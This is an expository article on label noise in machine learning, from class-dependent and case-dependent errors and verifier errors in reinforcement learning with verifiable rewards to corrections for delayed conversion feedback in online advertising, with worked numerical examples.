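# Label noise from aggregated feedback, delayed feedback and human judgement in training AI systems

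## What a wrong label is, and why errors tied to the class bias a model

Label noise means that some of the labels a machine-learning system learns from are wrong. A label is the answer that comes with a training example, such as "spam" for an email, "malignant" for a tissue sample, or a score of 1 for a correct piece of mathematics. People, instruments and computer programs supply these labels, and all of them make mistakes. Sometimes the right answer does not exist when training begins, because the outcome is months away. Sometimes a single score covers a hundred separate steps, or the only available label is a person's opinion.

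For some purposes, some labelling errors average out in a large enough data set, as measurement errors often do. But when the chance of an error depends on the true answer, the errors push a model's estimates in the same direction every time, and more data only narrows the estimates around the wrong value.

The target is the quantity the designer wants the model to predict or achieve. The true label, written y, is the correct value of the target for one case. The observed label is the value recorded for that case, which may be wrong but is the only one available for training. If a hospital wants to predict a disease, the target is whether a patient has it, the true label is whether one particular patient actually has it, and the observed label is the diagnosis in that patient's file.

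### How training uses the observed label

Supervised training adjusts a model to shrink the gap between its predictions and the observed labels. When the label is yes or no, the prediction is usually a probability. Given enough data and a flexible enough model, that probability approaches the frequency of positive labels among cases that look alike. To turn the probability into a decision, somebody picks a threshold, commonly 0.5, and treats every case above it as positive.

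Reinforcement learning replaces the label with a reward. The model being trained, called the policy, produces an output, receives a score for it, and becomes more likely to produce outputs that score well. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their preferences, and the reward model then scores the policy's outputs. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program called a verifier. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes how the verifier extracts the final answer and compares it with an answer key, or runs the policy's code against tests. The verifier's verdict of 1 or 0 serves as the observed label.

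Much RLVR work uses GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which samples a group of responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight responses are right and the verifier is accurate, the average reward is 0.25, each right response gets a score of about +1.73, and each wrong one gets about −0.58. If the verifier mistakenly passes one wrong response, that response and the two right ones each get about +1.29, and training makes all three more likely.

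### Kinds of noise, and the proxy label

*Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) gives the simplest model of noise. Its example is a customs official who learns to recognise smugglers by sight, from a period in which colleagues search every traveller. Occasionally a search misses contraband, or finds some that somebody else has hidden in an innocent person's bag. The model treats these errors as random noise in the strict sense, meaning that each verdict has the same probability of being wrong, independently of every other verdict and regardless of who the traveller is.

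Real searches probably miss stashes more often than they incriminate innocent people, so the two kinds of mistake need separate rates. The false positive rate, a, is the probability that a negative case gets a positive label. The false negative rate, b, is the probability that a positive case gets a negative label. If these rates depend only on the true label, the noise is class-dependent. *Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) gave the first general guarantees for training under this kind of noise, provided that a + b is below 1.

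With more than two classes, the rates fill a table called the transition matrix T, whose entry T(i,j) is the probability that a case of true class i is recorded as class j. For two classes, with the negatives first, the top row is 1 − a, a and the bottom row is b, 1 − b. Each row sums to 1. Layouts differ between papers. *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (de Juan, Mazuelas and colleagues, 2026) puts the true class in the columns, so its matrix is the transpose of this one. The paper calls the class-dependent assumption standard in the literature and adds that it has worked in practice even where the noise may vary from case to case.

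Often the chance of an error also depends on features of the case, and the noise is then called case-dependent. For example, a checker that compares strings will always reject "0.5" if the answer key has "1/2". An error that recurs whenever a case or a response has a certain property is a systematic error, and a model can learn it. Gupta and Joshi use "random" more broadly than Angluin and Laird did. They include class-dependent errors, because nothing about a response beyond its correctness helps to predict them.

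A proxy label is a different problem. It is a recorded quantity that stands in for a target no one measured, so it can be wrong about the target even if nobody made a mistake. Suppose the hospital has no diagnoses on file and trains its model on whether it billed a patient for treatment. The bills may be accurate, yet some sick people never came in. Rechecking the bills would not change the labels, whereas a second opinion would often change a noisy diagnosis. RLVR has the same difficulty. Gupta and Joshi point out that if the designer cares about valid reasoning, a correct final answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive, even though the checker correctly compared the answer with the key. The same set of rewards can therefore be free of error for one target and have many errors for another. Comparing a proxy with its target still gives rates a and b, and the algebra below then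 applies, but those rates will nearly always differ from case to case.

### A thousand cases and a plausible total

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have the disease. Its diagnostic procedure misses 40% of the sick (b = 0.40) and wrongly diagnoses 5% of the healthy (a = 0.05). On average, the files look like this:

| | Positive in the record | Negative in the record | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
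| Truly positive | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Truly negative | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 105 | 895 | 1,000 |

Of the 105 positive diagnoses, 45 (43%) belong to healthy people, and 40 sick patients are labelled negative. An auditor who checked only the overall rate would miss these errors, because 10.5% of the files are positive and an outside survey puts the disease rate among such patients at about 10%. The overall share of correct labels, 91.5%, is no better guide, since labelling every file negative would score 90%.

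The rates a and b are easy to confuse with the 43%. Each rate is the share of people in one true class, sick or healthy, whose diagnosis is wrong. The 43% is the share of positive diagnoses that are wrong, and the matching figure for negative diagnoses is 40 out of 895, or 4.5%. These last two figures depend on how common the disease is as well as on the quality of the diagnosis. If the disease were half as common and the procedure stayed the same, about 61% of the positive diagnoses would be wrong.

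The total is nearly correct only by coincidence. The two kinds of error cancel in the total when the true share of positives equals a / (a + b), here 0.05 / 0.45, or 11.1%, and the hospital's 10% happens to be close to that. If 200 of the patients had the disease, the files would contain 120 + 40 = 160 positives. If none had it, they would still contain 50.

In those figures, when the true count rises by 100, from 100 to 200, the recorded count rises by only 55, from 105 to 160. The ratio, 1 − a − b = 0.55, is called Youden's index, or J, and is the share of the true signal that survives class-dependent noise. Perfect labels have J = 1, but values well below that occur in current practice. In results that Gupta and Joshi collect for MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, which gives a J of about 0.90. A language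 model used as a verifier rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, which gives a J of about 0.50.

### From the true probability to the observed one

The same arithmetic works for an individual case. Let the true probability that a patient has the disease, given everything the model can see about that patient, be p. A positive label can come about in two ways. Either the patient is ill and the record is right, with probability (1 − b) × p, or the patient is healthy and the record is wrong, with probability a × (1 − p). Adding the two and collecting terms gives

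observed probability = a + (1 − a − b) × true probability.

Natarajan and colleagues base part of their analysis on this relation. *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues, 2015) derives a more general version, which also covers training sets of known positives and unlabelled cases. For class-dependent noise, the relation is a straight line that rises from a to 1 − b with slope J.

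| True probability | Observed, a = 0.05, b = 0.40 | Observed, a = 0, b = 0.40 | Observed, a = b = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.10 | 0.105 | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| 0.50 | 0.325 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | 0.435 | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| 0.90 | 0.545 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

Every column rises from top to bottom. As long as J is positive, a patient with a higher true probability also has a higher observed one, so a model that learns the observed probabilities perfectly will still rank patients in the right order. If the hospital only wants to call in the hundred patients most at risk, it can train on the bad files without correcting for the noise. The usual measure of ranking quality is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. Menon and colleagues show that the model with the highest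 AUC against the noisy record also has the highest AUC against the truth.

The measured AUC is lower, though. A flawless model, which scores all 100 sick patients above every healthy one, would reach an AUC of only 0.76 against the hospital's files, because every error in the files would count against it. A team unaware of the noise might well conclude that the model was mediocre.

Label errors tied to the class leave a model miscalibrated. A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match real frequencies, so that about 30% of the patients it puts at 30% are ill. At the hospital, a model that has learned the label probabilities exactly gives 60% to a patient who is certain to have the disease and 5% to one who is certain not to. It overstates the risk for anyone whose true probability is below 11.1% and understates it for everyone above. Testing the model on files held back from training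 will not reveal the problem, because those files contain the same errors and the model's probabilities will match their labels.

The decision threshold goes wrong for the same reason. Rearranging the relation gives

true probability = (observed probability − a) / (1 − a − b),

and setting the observed probability to 0.5 shows what a threshold of 0.5 really demands. In the hospital it demands a true probability of (0.5 − 0.05) / 0.55, or 0.82. A patient with a 70% chance of being ill comes out at 0.435, and the model sends that patient home. The middle column of the table describes records in which nobody ever gets a false positive label but 40% of the positives go missing. There an observed 0.5 corresponds to a true 0.5 / 0.6 = 0.83.

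If the rates are known, moving the threshold corrects the bias. A true probability of 0.5 corresponds to an observed probability of (1 + a − b) / 2, which is 0.325 for the hospital and 0.30 for the records with missing positives. Natarajan and colleagues prove that weighting the two kinds of mistake according to this number during training makes the noisy data lead to the same best classifier as clean data would. When a and b are equal, the formula gives 0.5, so symmetric noise of 20% doesn't change the ordinary threshold. Other thresholds still have to move. Under the same noise, a hospital that wants to treat everyone with at least a 10% chance of illness would have to set its threshold at 0.26. The probabilities in the last column also remain wrong everywhere except at 0.5.

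One threshold can be set without knowing the error rates. Balanced error is the average of a classifier's error rates on true positives and true negatives, and the classifier that minimises it puts the threshold at the overall share of positives. For the hospital, that is a true probability of 0.10, which corresponds to an observed 0.105, the share of positives in the files. Menon and colleagues prove that this always works, and they present evidence that balanced error and AUC are essentially the only measures immune in this way when the form of the corruption is arbitrary. Whether class-dependent noise matters therefore depends a good deal on what the model is for.

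### What more data can and cannot do

For patients whose true probability of illness is 0.70, the right decision is "positive". Their observed probability is 0.435, so a sample of 100 such patients should have about 43 or 44 positive labels, give or take 5. There is about an 8% chance that most of the labels will be positive, in which case a learner that follows the majority will reach the right decision. With 10,000 such patients, the margin falls from 5 percentage points to half a point, and the chance of a positive majority is practically zero. More data reduces the random variation around 0.435 but leaves the gap between 0.435 and 0.70 unchanged.

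The same split appears in the general theory. *To Aggregate or Not?* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), a paper about combining the labels of several annotators, sets an upper limit on how much worse a model trained on noisy labels can be than the best available model. Part of the limit shrinks as the number of cases grows. Another part is proportional to the average error rate of the labels (8.5% in the hospital's files) and does not depend on the number of cases. The limit only caps the damage and does not prove that any occurs. Symmetric noise, for example, has the same term in its limit but changes no decision at a threshold of 0.5. For asymmetric noise, however, the calculation for the patients at 0.70 shows that the damage is real.

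More data can make up for a weak signal. Two groups of patients with true probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7 differ by 0.4, but in the hospital's files they differ by only 0.55 × 0.4 = 0.22. The number of cases needed to tell two groups apart at a given level of confidence grows roughly with the inverse square of the difference between them, so noise multiplies it by about 1 / J². That factor is 3.3 for the hospital, where J = 0.55, 25 for J = 0.2 and 100 for J = 0.1. Angluin and Laird found the same pattern for a learner that picks, from a finite list of rules, the one that disagrees least with the data. If each label is wrong with probability η, a rule that errs on at least a fraction ε of cases disagrees with the noisy data more often than the correct rule does, by at least ε × (1 − 2η). For symmetric noise, 1 − 2η is J. As η approaches one half, this gap shrinks to zero and the number of examples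 needed to detect it grows without limit.

Menon and colleagues tested this on standard data sets by deliberately flipping labels, 100 times for each setting, and scoring the resulting models against clean labels. With their heavier noise, which flipped 40% of the negatives and 20% of the positives (J = 0.4), the shortfall from a perfect AUC roughly doubled on a collection of spam and ordinary emails, from 2.5% to 4.9%. On MNIST, a much larger set of handwritten digits, it rose only from 0.9% to 1.2%. This roughly matches the theory, which predicts that a model can still learn to rank examples despite the noise but needs more data to do so, so a larger set should suffer less. However, the noise in these experiments was exactly class-dependent because the researchers had added it themselves.

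When a + b reaches 1, J is zero and no amount of data helps. The line that relates true to observed probability is flat, so every patient has the same chance of a positive label, ill or not, and the labels carry no information about the disease. When J is negative, the line slopes downward, and a model trained on the record ranks the patients in reverse. Angluin and Laird observe that labels which are wrong more than half the time still contain information, but that they can equally be treated as labels for the opposite rule, with a lower error rate. A designer who knew that J was negative could swap the labels. But the sign of J usually can't be determined from the record alone, so the theory has to assume from the start that J is positive.

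Labels this bad are easy to overlook when the condition is rare. If 100 of 10,000 patients are ill, a procedure that finds only one of them (b = 0.99) and has a false positive rate of 2% (a = 0.02) also labels 198 healthy people as ill. Its labels are 97% correct, but J is −0.01, so a positive diagnosis is very slight evidence of good health. A procedure that misses 60% of the sick but has a false positive rate of 5% has a J of 0.35 and supports a good ranking. Gupta and Joshi note that the same factor J scales the reward signal in RLVR, since GRPO's subtraction of the group average cancels a.

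### When the error depends on the case

All of this rests on a and b being the same for every case of a class. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, drop that assumption and let both rates vary with the features x of the case. The relation keeps its form,

observed probability = a(x) + (1 − a(x) − b(x)) × true probability,

but it no longer describes a single line. Each case may have a line of its own, and nothing guarantees that the order of the cases comes through.

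Suppose two clinics send patients to the hospital. The first seldom orders the confirming test and misses 60% of its sick patients, while the second misses 10%. Both wrongly diagnose 5% of the healthy. A patient at the first clinic with a 0.80 probability of being sick has a 0.33 probability of being labelled sick. A patient at the second with a 0.50 probability of being sick has a 0.475 probability of being labelled sick. A model trained on these labels will rank the second patient above the first, and more reliably as it gets more data, even though J is well above zero at both clinics. The model has correctly learned that patients at the first clinic get fewer positive labels, but this difference has nothing to do with their health.

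In an intermediate case, the chance of an error varies from patient to patient but stays below one half, and for any given patient it is the same whether or not they are ill. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan prove that the threshold of 0.5 is then still correct, provided the model is flexible enough. The ranking of patients can change, however. A patient with a true probability of 0.90 and an error rate of 40% comes out at 0.58, while one with 0.70 and 5% comes out at 0.68. Both are still above 0.5, but they are in the wrong order. Unequal class-dependent noise instead preserves the order and shifts the threshold, so a designer who does not know which kind of noise is present cannot tell whether to rely on the threshold or the ranking.

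The decisions can also fail if the error rate exceeds one half for even a small group. Angluin and Laird give an example with two kinds of item, both truly positive. The first kind makes up 10% of the data, and its labels are wrong 60% of the time. The second makes up 90%, and its labels are wrong 48% of the time. The correct rule, which calls everything positive, disagrees with 49.2% of the labels. A false rule that calls only the second kind positive disagrees with 47.2%. Any method that picks the rule that best fits the labels will therefore choose the false one, even though most of the labels are correct.

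Some case-dependent noise is milder. Human annotators tend to make mistakes on hard cases, where the true probability is near one half, and to get the clear ones right. Menon and colleagues show in the 2016 paper that the ranking survives when error rates peak near one half and fall as the probability approaches 0 or 1, given one further condition on how the two rates differ. They tested this on images of the handwritten digits 6 and 7, flipping labels mostly near the boundary between the two. A plain linear classifier classified 94% of the clean test images correctly with 30% of the labels flipped, 83% with 39% flipped, and 69% with 45% flipped. The classifier tolerated considerable noise, but the noise was artificial and the task was easy.

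Designers cannot count on errors following this pattern. The clinic that skips the confirming test misses obvious cases as well as doubtful ones, and the string-matching checker rejects "0.5" however easy the problem was. In both examples the error depends on a feature unrelated to how hard the case is, so the result about boundary cases does not apply. The errors are also hard to estimate from the record. For each kind of case, the record gives only the observed probability, which depends on three unknowns: the true probability and the two error rates. Under class-dependent noise, all cases share the same two rates, which makes estimation easier. If the rates can vary freely from case to case, many different sets of true probabilities fit the record equally well.

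## Labels recorded before the outcome has arrived

An online advertising system is trained to predict which clicks lead to a purchase. Some customers buy within minutes, and others buy two weeks later. If the system labels every click after one day, a click that leads to a purchase on day nine gets a negative label, because the customer has not bought anything yet. Researchers use the term delayed feedback for this situation, in which negative labels are provisional and some later turn out to be wrong.

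Let w be the observation window, the time the system waits before it records a label. The false negative rate is then the probability that a positive outcome takes longer than w to arrive,

b(w) = P(delay > w, given that the true label is positive).

The false-negative rate b(w) is the share of positives whose outcome has not arrived within the waiting window w. It falls as the window grows and reaches zero once the window is longer than the longest delay. If outcomes cannot be undone, the false-positive rate a is zero, so J = 1 − a − b(w) becomes 1 − b(w), the share of positives that have already arrived. The observed probability of a positive is then J times the true probability.

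A provisional negative differs from a missing label and from a mistaken one. A missing label leaves a visible blank, and a designer can drop the case or ask for the answer. A provisional negative looks exactly like a final one unless the file also gives the age of the case. A mistaken label, such as a misread tissue sample, stays wrong however long anybody waits, whereas time alone reveals the answer to a delayed one. (People who approve an answer before its consequences appear also label too early, but their approval is a judgement that may never come up for revision.)

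### Purchases after a click

Most of the research comes from advertising, because many advertisers pay only when a click leads to a purchase or some other agreed action, called a conversion. To compare such offers, the platform has to predict the probability of a conversion. If an advertiser offers $20 per purchase and 10% of clicks convert, a click is worth $2.00 to the platform, but a platform that predicts 6.1% will value it at only $1.22. The platform therefore needs accurate probabilities as well as a correct ranking of clicks.

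The standard public data set is a 60-day log of more than 15 million clicks from the advertising company Criteo. The log counts a purchase only if it happens within 30 days of the click. This limit, called the attribution window, defines the true label by convention, so a purchase on day 31 counts as no purchase. *Asymptotically Unbiased Estimation for Delayed Feedback Modeling via Label Correction* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2022) tabulates the delays in this log and in one from Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site. The last column of the table below applies the Criteo delays to an imaginary advertisement with a true conversion rate of 10%.

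| Time since click | Purchases arrived, Taobao | Purchases arrived, Criteo | False negative rate, Criteo | Recorded rate if the true rate is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 61% | 42% | 58% | 4.2% |
| 12 hours | 74% | 56% | 44% | 5.6% |
| 1 day | 78% | 61% | 39% | 6.1% |
| 3 days | 85% | 71% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 7 days | 91% | 81% | 19% | 8.1% |
| 30 days | 100% | 100% | 0% | 10% |

The returns to waiting diminish quickly. On Criteo, extending the window from half an hour to a day captures another 19% of the purchases, and the next 20% takes six more days.

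A log collected at a single moment contains clicks of different ages, and the label error rate varies with age. The newest clicks have the least accurate labels, but they are also the most informative about current customers.

### Fresh data or final labels

Waiting the full 30 days would remove the errors, but by then the advertisements and the customers will have changed. Ktena, Tejani and colleagues (2019) describe this problem at Twitter, where new campaigns keep entering the traffic. Their paper, *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction*, reports that in internal tests even a five-minute delay in updating the model could seriously harm its performance.

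Chen and colleagues measured the trade-off between fresh data and correct labels by replaying the Criteo log hour by hour. A model trained on the earlier part of the log and then frozen reached an AUC of 0.8307 on later clicks. A model updated each hour with the true labels, which no real system could have had yet, reached 0.8500. A third model, updated each hour with labels that were recorded after a window of at most an hour and never corrected, reached only 0.8098, so the harm from the provisional labels outweighed the benefit of fresh data. When the researchers counted only purchases within one day as positive, far fewer labels were wrong, and the model updated with uncorrected labels reached 0.8384, compared with 0.8285 for the frozen model.

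Ktena and colleagues compared windows on clicks at Twitter, where they treated the label after nine hours as final. Their measure, relative cross entropy, is the percentage by which a model's predictions improve on always predicting the average rate. Training on labels from a one-hour window gave 8.02, and a nine-hour window gave 11.21. The gain from better labels far outweighed the loss from less fresh data, which is hard to reconcile with the warning about five minutes. The best window probably depends on how quickly the traffic changes and how slowly the outcomes arrive, so a result from one platform is a poor guide to another.

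### Modelling the delay

In 2014 Olivier Chapelle proposed a way to train on recent clicks without treating their labels as final. As Ktena and colleagues describe it, the method trains two models together. One predicts the probability p that a click will ever convert. The other predicts the rate r at which eventual buyers make their purchases. It assumes that delays follow an exponential distribution, so the probability that an eventual buyer has not yet bought after time e is exp(−r e). Both p and r depend on the features of the click.

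A click that converted after a delay d contributes p × r × exp(−r d) to the likelihood, the probability the models assign to the observed data. A click that has not converted after an elapsed time e contributes

1 − p + p exp(−r e).

The term 1 − p is the probability that a person will never buy, and the rest is the probability that they will buy but have not done so yet. Training adjusts the two models to make the whole log as probable as possible. Afterwards the system keeps only the conversion model.

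If p = 0.10 and r = 0.94 per day, 61% of buyers purchase within a day. For a click that is one day old and unconverted, the expression gives 0.90 + 0.039 = 0.939, so the chance that a purchase is still to come is 0.039 / 0.939 = 4.2%. After three days the chance falls to 0.7%, and the click counts as nearly a full negative. At the moment of the click, e is zero and the expression equals 1 for any p, so a brand-new click has no influence on the estimate.

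We need older clicks to distinguish a low conversion rate from a long delay, because the two can look almost the same in recent clicks. If 10% of people who click will eventually buy, at a rate of 0.10 per day, about 0.95% of all those who clicked will have bought after one day. If 20% will eventually buy, at a rate of 0.05 per day, the figure is about 0.98%.

The exponential assumption is also doubtful. A single exponential curve fitted to Criteo's one-day figure would put 2% of purchases within 30 minutes and 99.9% within a week, but the real figures are 42% and 81%. Letting r vary between clicks helps, because a mixture of quick and slow buyers produces many early purchases and a long tail, but only as far as the features distinguish quick buyers from slow ones. In tests by Ktena and colleagues, the method scored 17.32 on Criteo with a simple linear model, against 17.26 for ordinary training,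 a difference too small to count. On Twitter's data with a neural network, it scored 12.11 against 7.81, a clear gain, though simpler corrections did better. Chen and colleagues tried the method on their Taobao data and could not get it to converge.

### Positives and unlabelled cases

Chapelle's model treats an unconverted click as unlabelled, which connects it to an older branch of statistics called positive-unlabelled learning. In this setting, the data contain some known positives and a large remainder that may be positive or negative. For example, a biologist may know some of the proteins that have a certain function but have no confirmed list of those that lack it.

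The usual assumption is that every positive has the same probability c of carrying a label, regardless of its features. This is class-dependent noise without false positives, and c is another name for J. With the Criteo delays and a one-day window, c is 0.61, and a click with a true probability of 10% has an observed probability, g, of 0.061. The chance that an unlabelled case is really positive is

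((1 − c) / c) × (g / (1 − g)),

which comes to 4.2%, the same as the delay model gave for a one-day-old click. A designer can then train on each unlabelled click as 0.042 of a positive and 0.958 of a negative.

In most applications, the difficulty is finding c. One method that Ktena and colleagues describe averages g over the known positives. This works if every positive has a true probability of 1, because g then equals c. Purchases are far less predictable. If every click had a 10% chance of converting, the average would be 0.061, a tenth of the correct c. With delayed feedback, c is easier to estimate, because old clicks show what share of purchases arrives within a day. But c varies with the age of the click, because a click that leads to a purchase is much less likely to have been labelled positive after an hour than after a week. Chapelle modelled time explicitly for this reason.

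### Recording a negative now and a positive later

Ktena and colleagues studied a scheme that labels every advertisement negative as soon as it is shown. If the user later clicks, the system adds a second copy of the case with a positive label and keeps the negative one.

Suppose N cases have the same features and a true probability p. The training data will eventually hold N negatives, one for every case, and pN positives. The share of positives is

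q = pN / (N + pN) = p / (1 + p).

A true probability p of 10% becomes a prediction q of 9.1%, and a true 50% becomes 33.3%. Even a certain positive gets a prediction of only 50%, because its original negative label is still in the data. Solving for p gives p = q / (1 − q), which the system can use to correct the output of a model trained in the ordinary way. The paper calls this fake negative calibration.

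The alternative is to weight the examples during training. Importance weighting multiplies each example's contribution by its true frequency divided by its recorded frequency, which gives a weight of 1 + p for a positive and (1 − p)(1 + p) for a negative. An appendix to the paper derives a simpler pair, 1 and 1 − p. For example, if p is 10%, a thousand cases produce 1,000 recorded negatives and 100 positives. Weighting the negatives by 0.9 and the positives by 1 restores the true 900 and 100. Since p is unknown, the system uses the model's current prediction f instead and treats the weight as a constant when computing the update. The slope of the loss with respect to f is then proportional to (f − p) / f, so training lowers a prediction that is too high, raises one that is too low, and settles at p.

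Both corrections assume that the data contain as many positives as the clicks will eventually produce. This holds in a steady stream, where purchases from earlier clicks make up for those still to come, but a new campaign has no earlier clicks. If its clicks are all one day old and follow the Criteo delays, the data contain 61 positives per 1,000 clicks instead of the eventual 100, and the calibration formula returns 6.1% instead of 10%.

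On Twitter's stored data, with a neural network trained on 668 million examples, ordinary training scored 7.81, weighting 13.54 and calibration 13.58. In a week-long live test, weighting and calibration raised revenue per thousand requests by 55% and 54% over ordinary training. These large gains are over a weak baseline, since the control model learned from the uncorrected negatives and did not wait for better labels. In the offline comparison of windows, a model that waited nine hours scored 11.21 and a version of the weighting scored 11.47. A third correction, borrowed from positive-unlabelled learning, reversed one earlier negative update whenever a positive arrived. It did equally well offline (13.57) but diverged within two days in the live test.

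### Waiting briefly, and adding the final negatives

Later methods changed which examples enter the training data, and when. Elapsed-time sampling, which Chen and colleagues describe as ES-DFM, restores a short waiting window. The system waits, for example, 30 minutes before labelling a click, and adds a positive copy later only if the purchase comes after the window closes. Clicks that lead to a purchase within the window therefore never enter the data as negatives.

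Gu, Sheng and colleagues (2021) objected in *Real Negatives Matter* that this overrepresents the kinds of click that convert late, because only those clicks appear twice. Their method, DEFER, enters every click a second time with its final label, positive or negative, so the mix of features stays the same. The table follows 1,000 clicks, of which 100 will convert, 42 of them within half an hour.

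| Scheme | Negatives entered | Positives entered | Recorded rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait 30 minutes, never correct | 958 | 42 | 4.2% |
| No wait, add every positive later | 1,000 | 100 | 9.1% |
| Elapsed-time sampling | 958 | 100 | 9.5% |
| DEFER | 1,858 | 142 | 7.1% |
| Truth | 900 | 100 | 10% |

DEFER's raw rate is further from the true rate than elapsed-time sampling's, so DEFER relies more on its weights. In this example, its weights are 1.41 for positives and 0.97 for negatives, compared with 1.06 and 0.99 for elapsed-time sampling. Both methods need an additional model to predict which clicks will convert late, and the weights are only as accurate as that model.

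The earlier methods treat all 958 recorded negatives the same, although 58 of them are buyers. DEFUSE, proposed by Chen and colleagues, estimates the probability that a recorded negative is false (58 / 958, or 6%, in the example) and counts that fraction of it as a positive in training. The older weights, if they are exact, already turn the 958 negatives and 100 positives of elapsed-time sampling back into the correct ratio of nine to one. So although the paper presents DEFUSE as removing a bias in those weights, the improvement more likely comes from how the methods behave when the weights are only estimates.

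Both papers measure the AUC gap between a frozen model and a model trained on true labels, then compare methods by how much of that gap each method closes.

| Method | Gu and colleagues, Criteo | Chen and colleagues, Criteo, 30-day purchases | Chen and colleagues, Criteo, one-day purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| No wait, weighted | 77% | 36% | 33% |
| Elapsed-time sampling | 84% | 46% | 92% |
| DEFER | 90% | 39% | 94% |
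| DEFUSE | not tested | 52% | 95% |

The two sets of experiments started from different frozen models, so percentages in different columns are hardly comparable. Within each column, a short wait always improves results, and for one-day purchases it accounts for nearly all of the improvement. The evidence for DEFER is weaker, since it beats elapsed-time sampling in two columns but does worse in the other. Chen and colleagues attribute this loss to the 30-day-old negatives that DEFER feeds back into training. Gu and colleagues had avoided most of that staleness by treating clicks as final negatives early, and found that doing so after three days worked best.

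DEFUSE raises AUC only slightly on the 30-day task, from 0.8396 to 0.8408. When the researchers marked which negatives were false, the method reached 0.8426, so better guesses about those negatives would improve it more than the change of formula did. Small differences can matter commercially, and the researchers regard even 0.1 percentage points of AUC as substantial. A variant that models quick and late purchases separately raised conversions by 2.28% in a live test. *Online Conversion Rate Prediction via Multi-Interval Screening and Synthesizing under Delayed Feedback* (Liu, Ao and colleagues, 2024) describes a shared network with several outputs, each trained with a different window, instead of a single window for the whole model. A small second model determines how far to rely on each output.

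### Correcting the labels in a stored log

Many companies retrain daily or weekly on a stored log instead of updating continuously. *Unbiased Delayed Feedback Label Correction for Conversion Rate Prediction* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) proposes a method for this setting called ULC. A correction model estimates the probability that an unconverted click will still convert, given its features and its age. The click then enters training as part positive and part negative, weighted by that probability, as in positive-unlabelled learning. The paper proves that if the estimated probabilities are exact, the expected loss equals the loss with true labels.

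The correction model needs examples of negatives that later became positives, but a log that ends today contains none marked as such. ULC gets them by setting an earlier cutoff, for instance a week ago. It takes the clicks that had not converted by the cutoff and checks which of them converted in the following week. Clicks whose purchases have still not arrived today remain mislabelled, so the correction model's training data has a milder form of the same problem. An earlier cutoff catches more late purchases but trains the model on older behaviour. On Criteo, a cutoff about a week before the end of the log worked best.

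Across four network designs, ULC closed an average of 78% of the AUC gap between training on uncorrected labels and training on true ones. Chapelle's model closed 20% to 24%, and an importance-weighting method closed 45% to 55%. These percentages are not directly comparable with those in the table above, which measure a different gap in a different setting. ULC is weakest when purchases take longest to arrive, with the correction model's AUC for distinguishing false negatives from real negatives falling from 0.87 for the quickest fifth of late purchases to 0.78 for the slowest.

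### When delays differ between cases

A single correction for everybody works only if the delay doesn't depend on the features. Gu and colleagues point out that people take longer to buy expensive products than cheap ones. If all products have the same window, expensive ones therefore have a higher false negative rate, and the noise is case-dependent, as it was at the two clinics that sent patients to the hospital.

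In lending, labels recorded too early can make riskier loans look safer. Suppose a lender labels a borrower positive if they default at any time during a three-year loan. An old type of loan has run its full term, and 8% of its borrowers defaulted. A new type has been on sale for six months. Eventually 12% of its borrowers will default, but only a quarter of those defaults come in the first six months, so only 3% are labelled positive so far. A model trained on these labels would predict far fewer defaults on the new loans than on the old ones. The lender might try to correct for this using the timing of defaults on the old loans. If half of those came within six months, the lender would double the 3% to 6%, which is still below 8%. The correction fails because the new borrowers default later in the loan than the old ones did, and nobody can observe that yet.

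Most of the methods above let the delay depend on features, so they can account for differences seen in past data, but they assume the relation between features and delay stays the same. If a sale makes customers buy sooner, so that 80% of purchases arrive within a day instead of 61%, an advertisement whose conversion rate is still 10% will have a measured rate of 8% after one day. Dividing by the old 0.61 gives an estimate of 13.1%, and the platform will bid as if demand had risen.

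The designer's actions can also change the delay. *Uplift Modeling with Delayed Feedback* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies phone notifications, where sending more messages may lead people to switch notifications off sooner. Suppose 20% of users will eventually switch them off whether they get two messages a day or six. If 80% of the switch-offs in the six-message group happen within a week, against 50% in the two-message group, the recorded rates after a week are 16% and 10%. The extra messages appear to have made six more users in every hundred switch off notifications, but they only made users do it sooner.

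Zheng and colleagues prove that a treatment's eventual effect can be recovered under certain conditions. The data must include everything that influences both the treatment and the outcome. Among people with the same features, how long the system observes a person must be unrelated to how that person responds. Some people must also be observed for longer than the longest delay, a condition that a new product cannot meet. Their method models outcomes and response times together for each treatment. In simulations, it cut the error in the estimated average effect from 0.071 to 0.019, compared with the same kind of model without delays. The advantage disappeared when the observation time was long enough for nearly every response to arrive. They also used data on AIDS patients, job training and twin births, but simulated the treatments, outcomes and delays, so those tests do not show how real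 patients respond over time. A 14-day live test on the video app Douyin, with more than a billion users, found 0.26% fewer cumulative switch-offs, with a margin of error of 0.24 percentage points.

### Outcomes that later events undo

Every formula so far treats a positive label as final, but customers return goods. If the target is a purchase that the customer keeps, the record contains false positives until the refunds come in. For example, 1,000 clicks might lead to 100 purchases, 20 of which will be refunded. With the Criteo delays, 81 of the purchases have been recorded after a week. If no refunds have come through yet and quick and slow buyers return goods equally often, about 16 of those 81 will be refunded later, and about 15 purchases that customers will keep are still missing. The recorded rate of 8.1% is almost exactly the true 8%, yet about 31 labels are wrong. Half an hour after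 the click there were only 8 false positives, so until the refunds start, waiting adds false positives while reducing the number of missing purchases.

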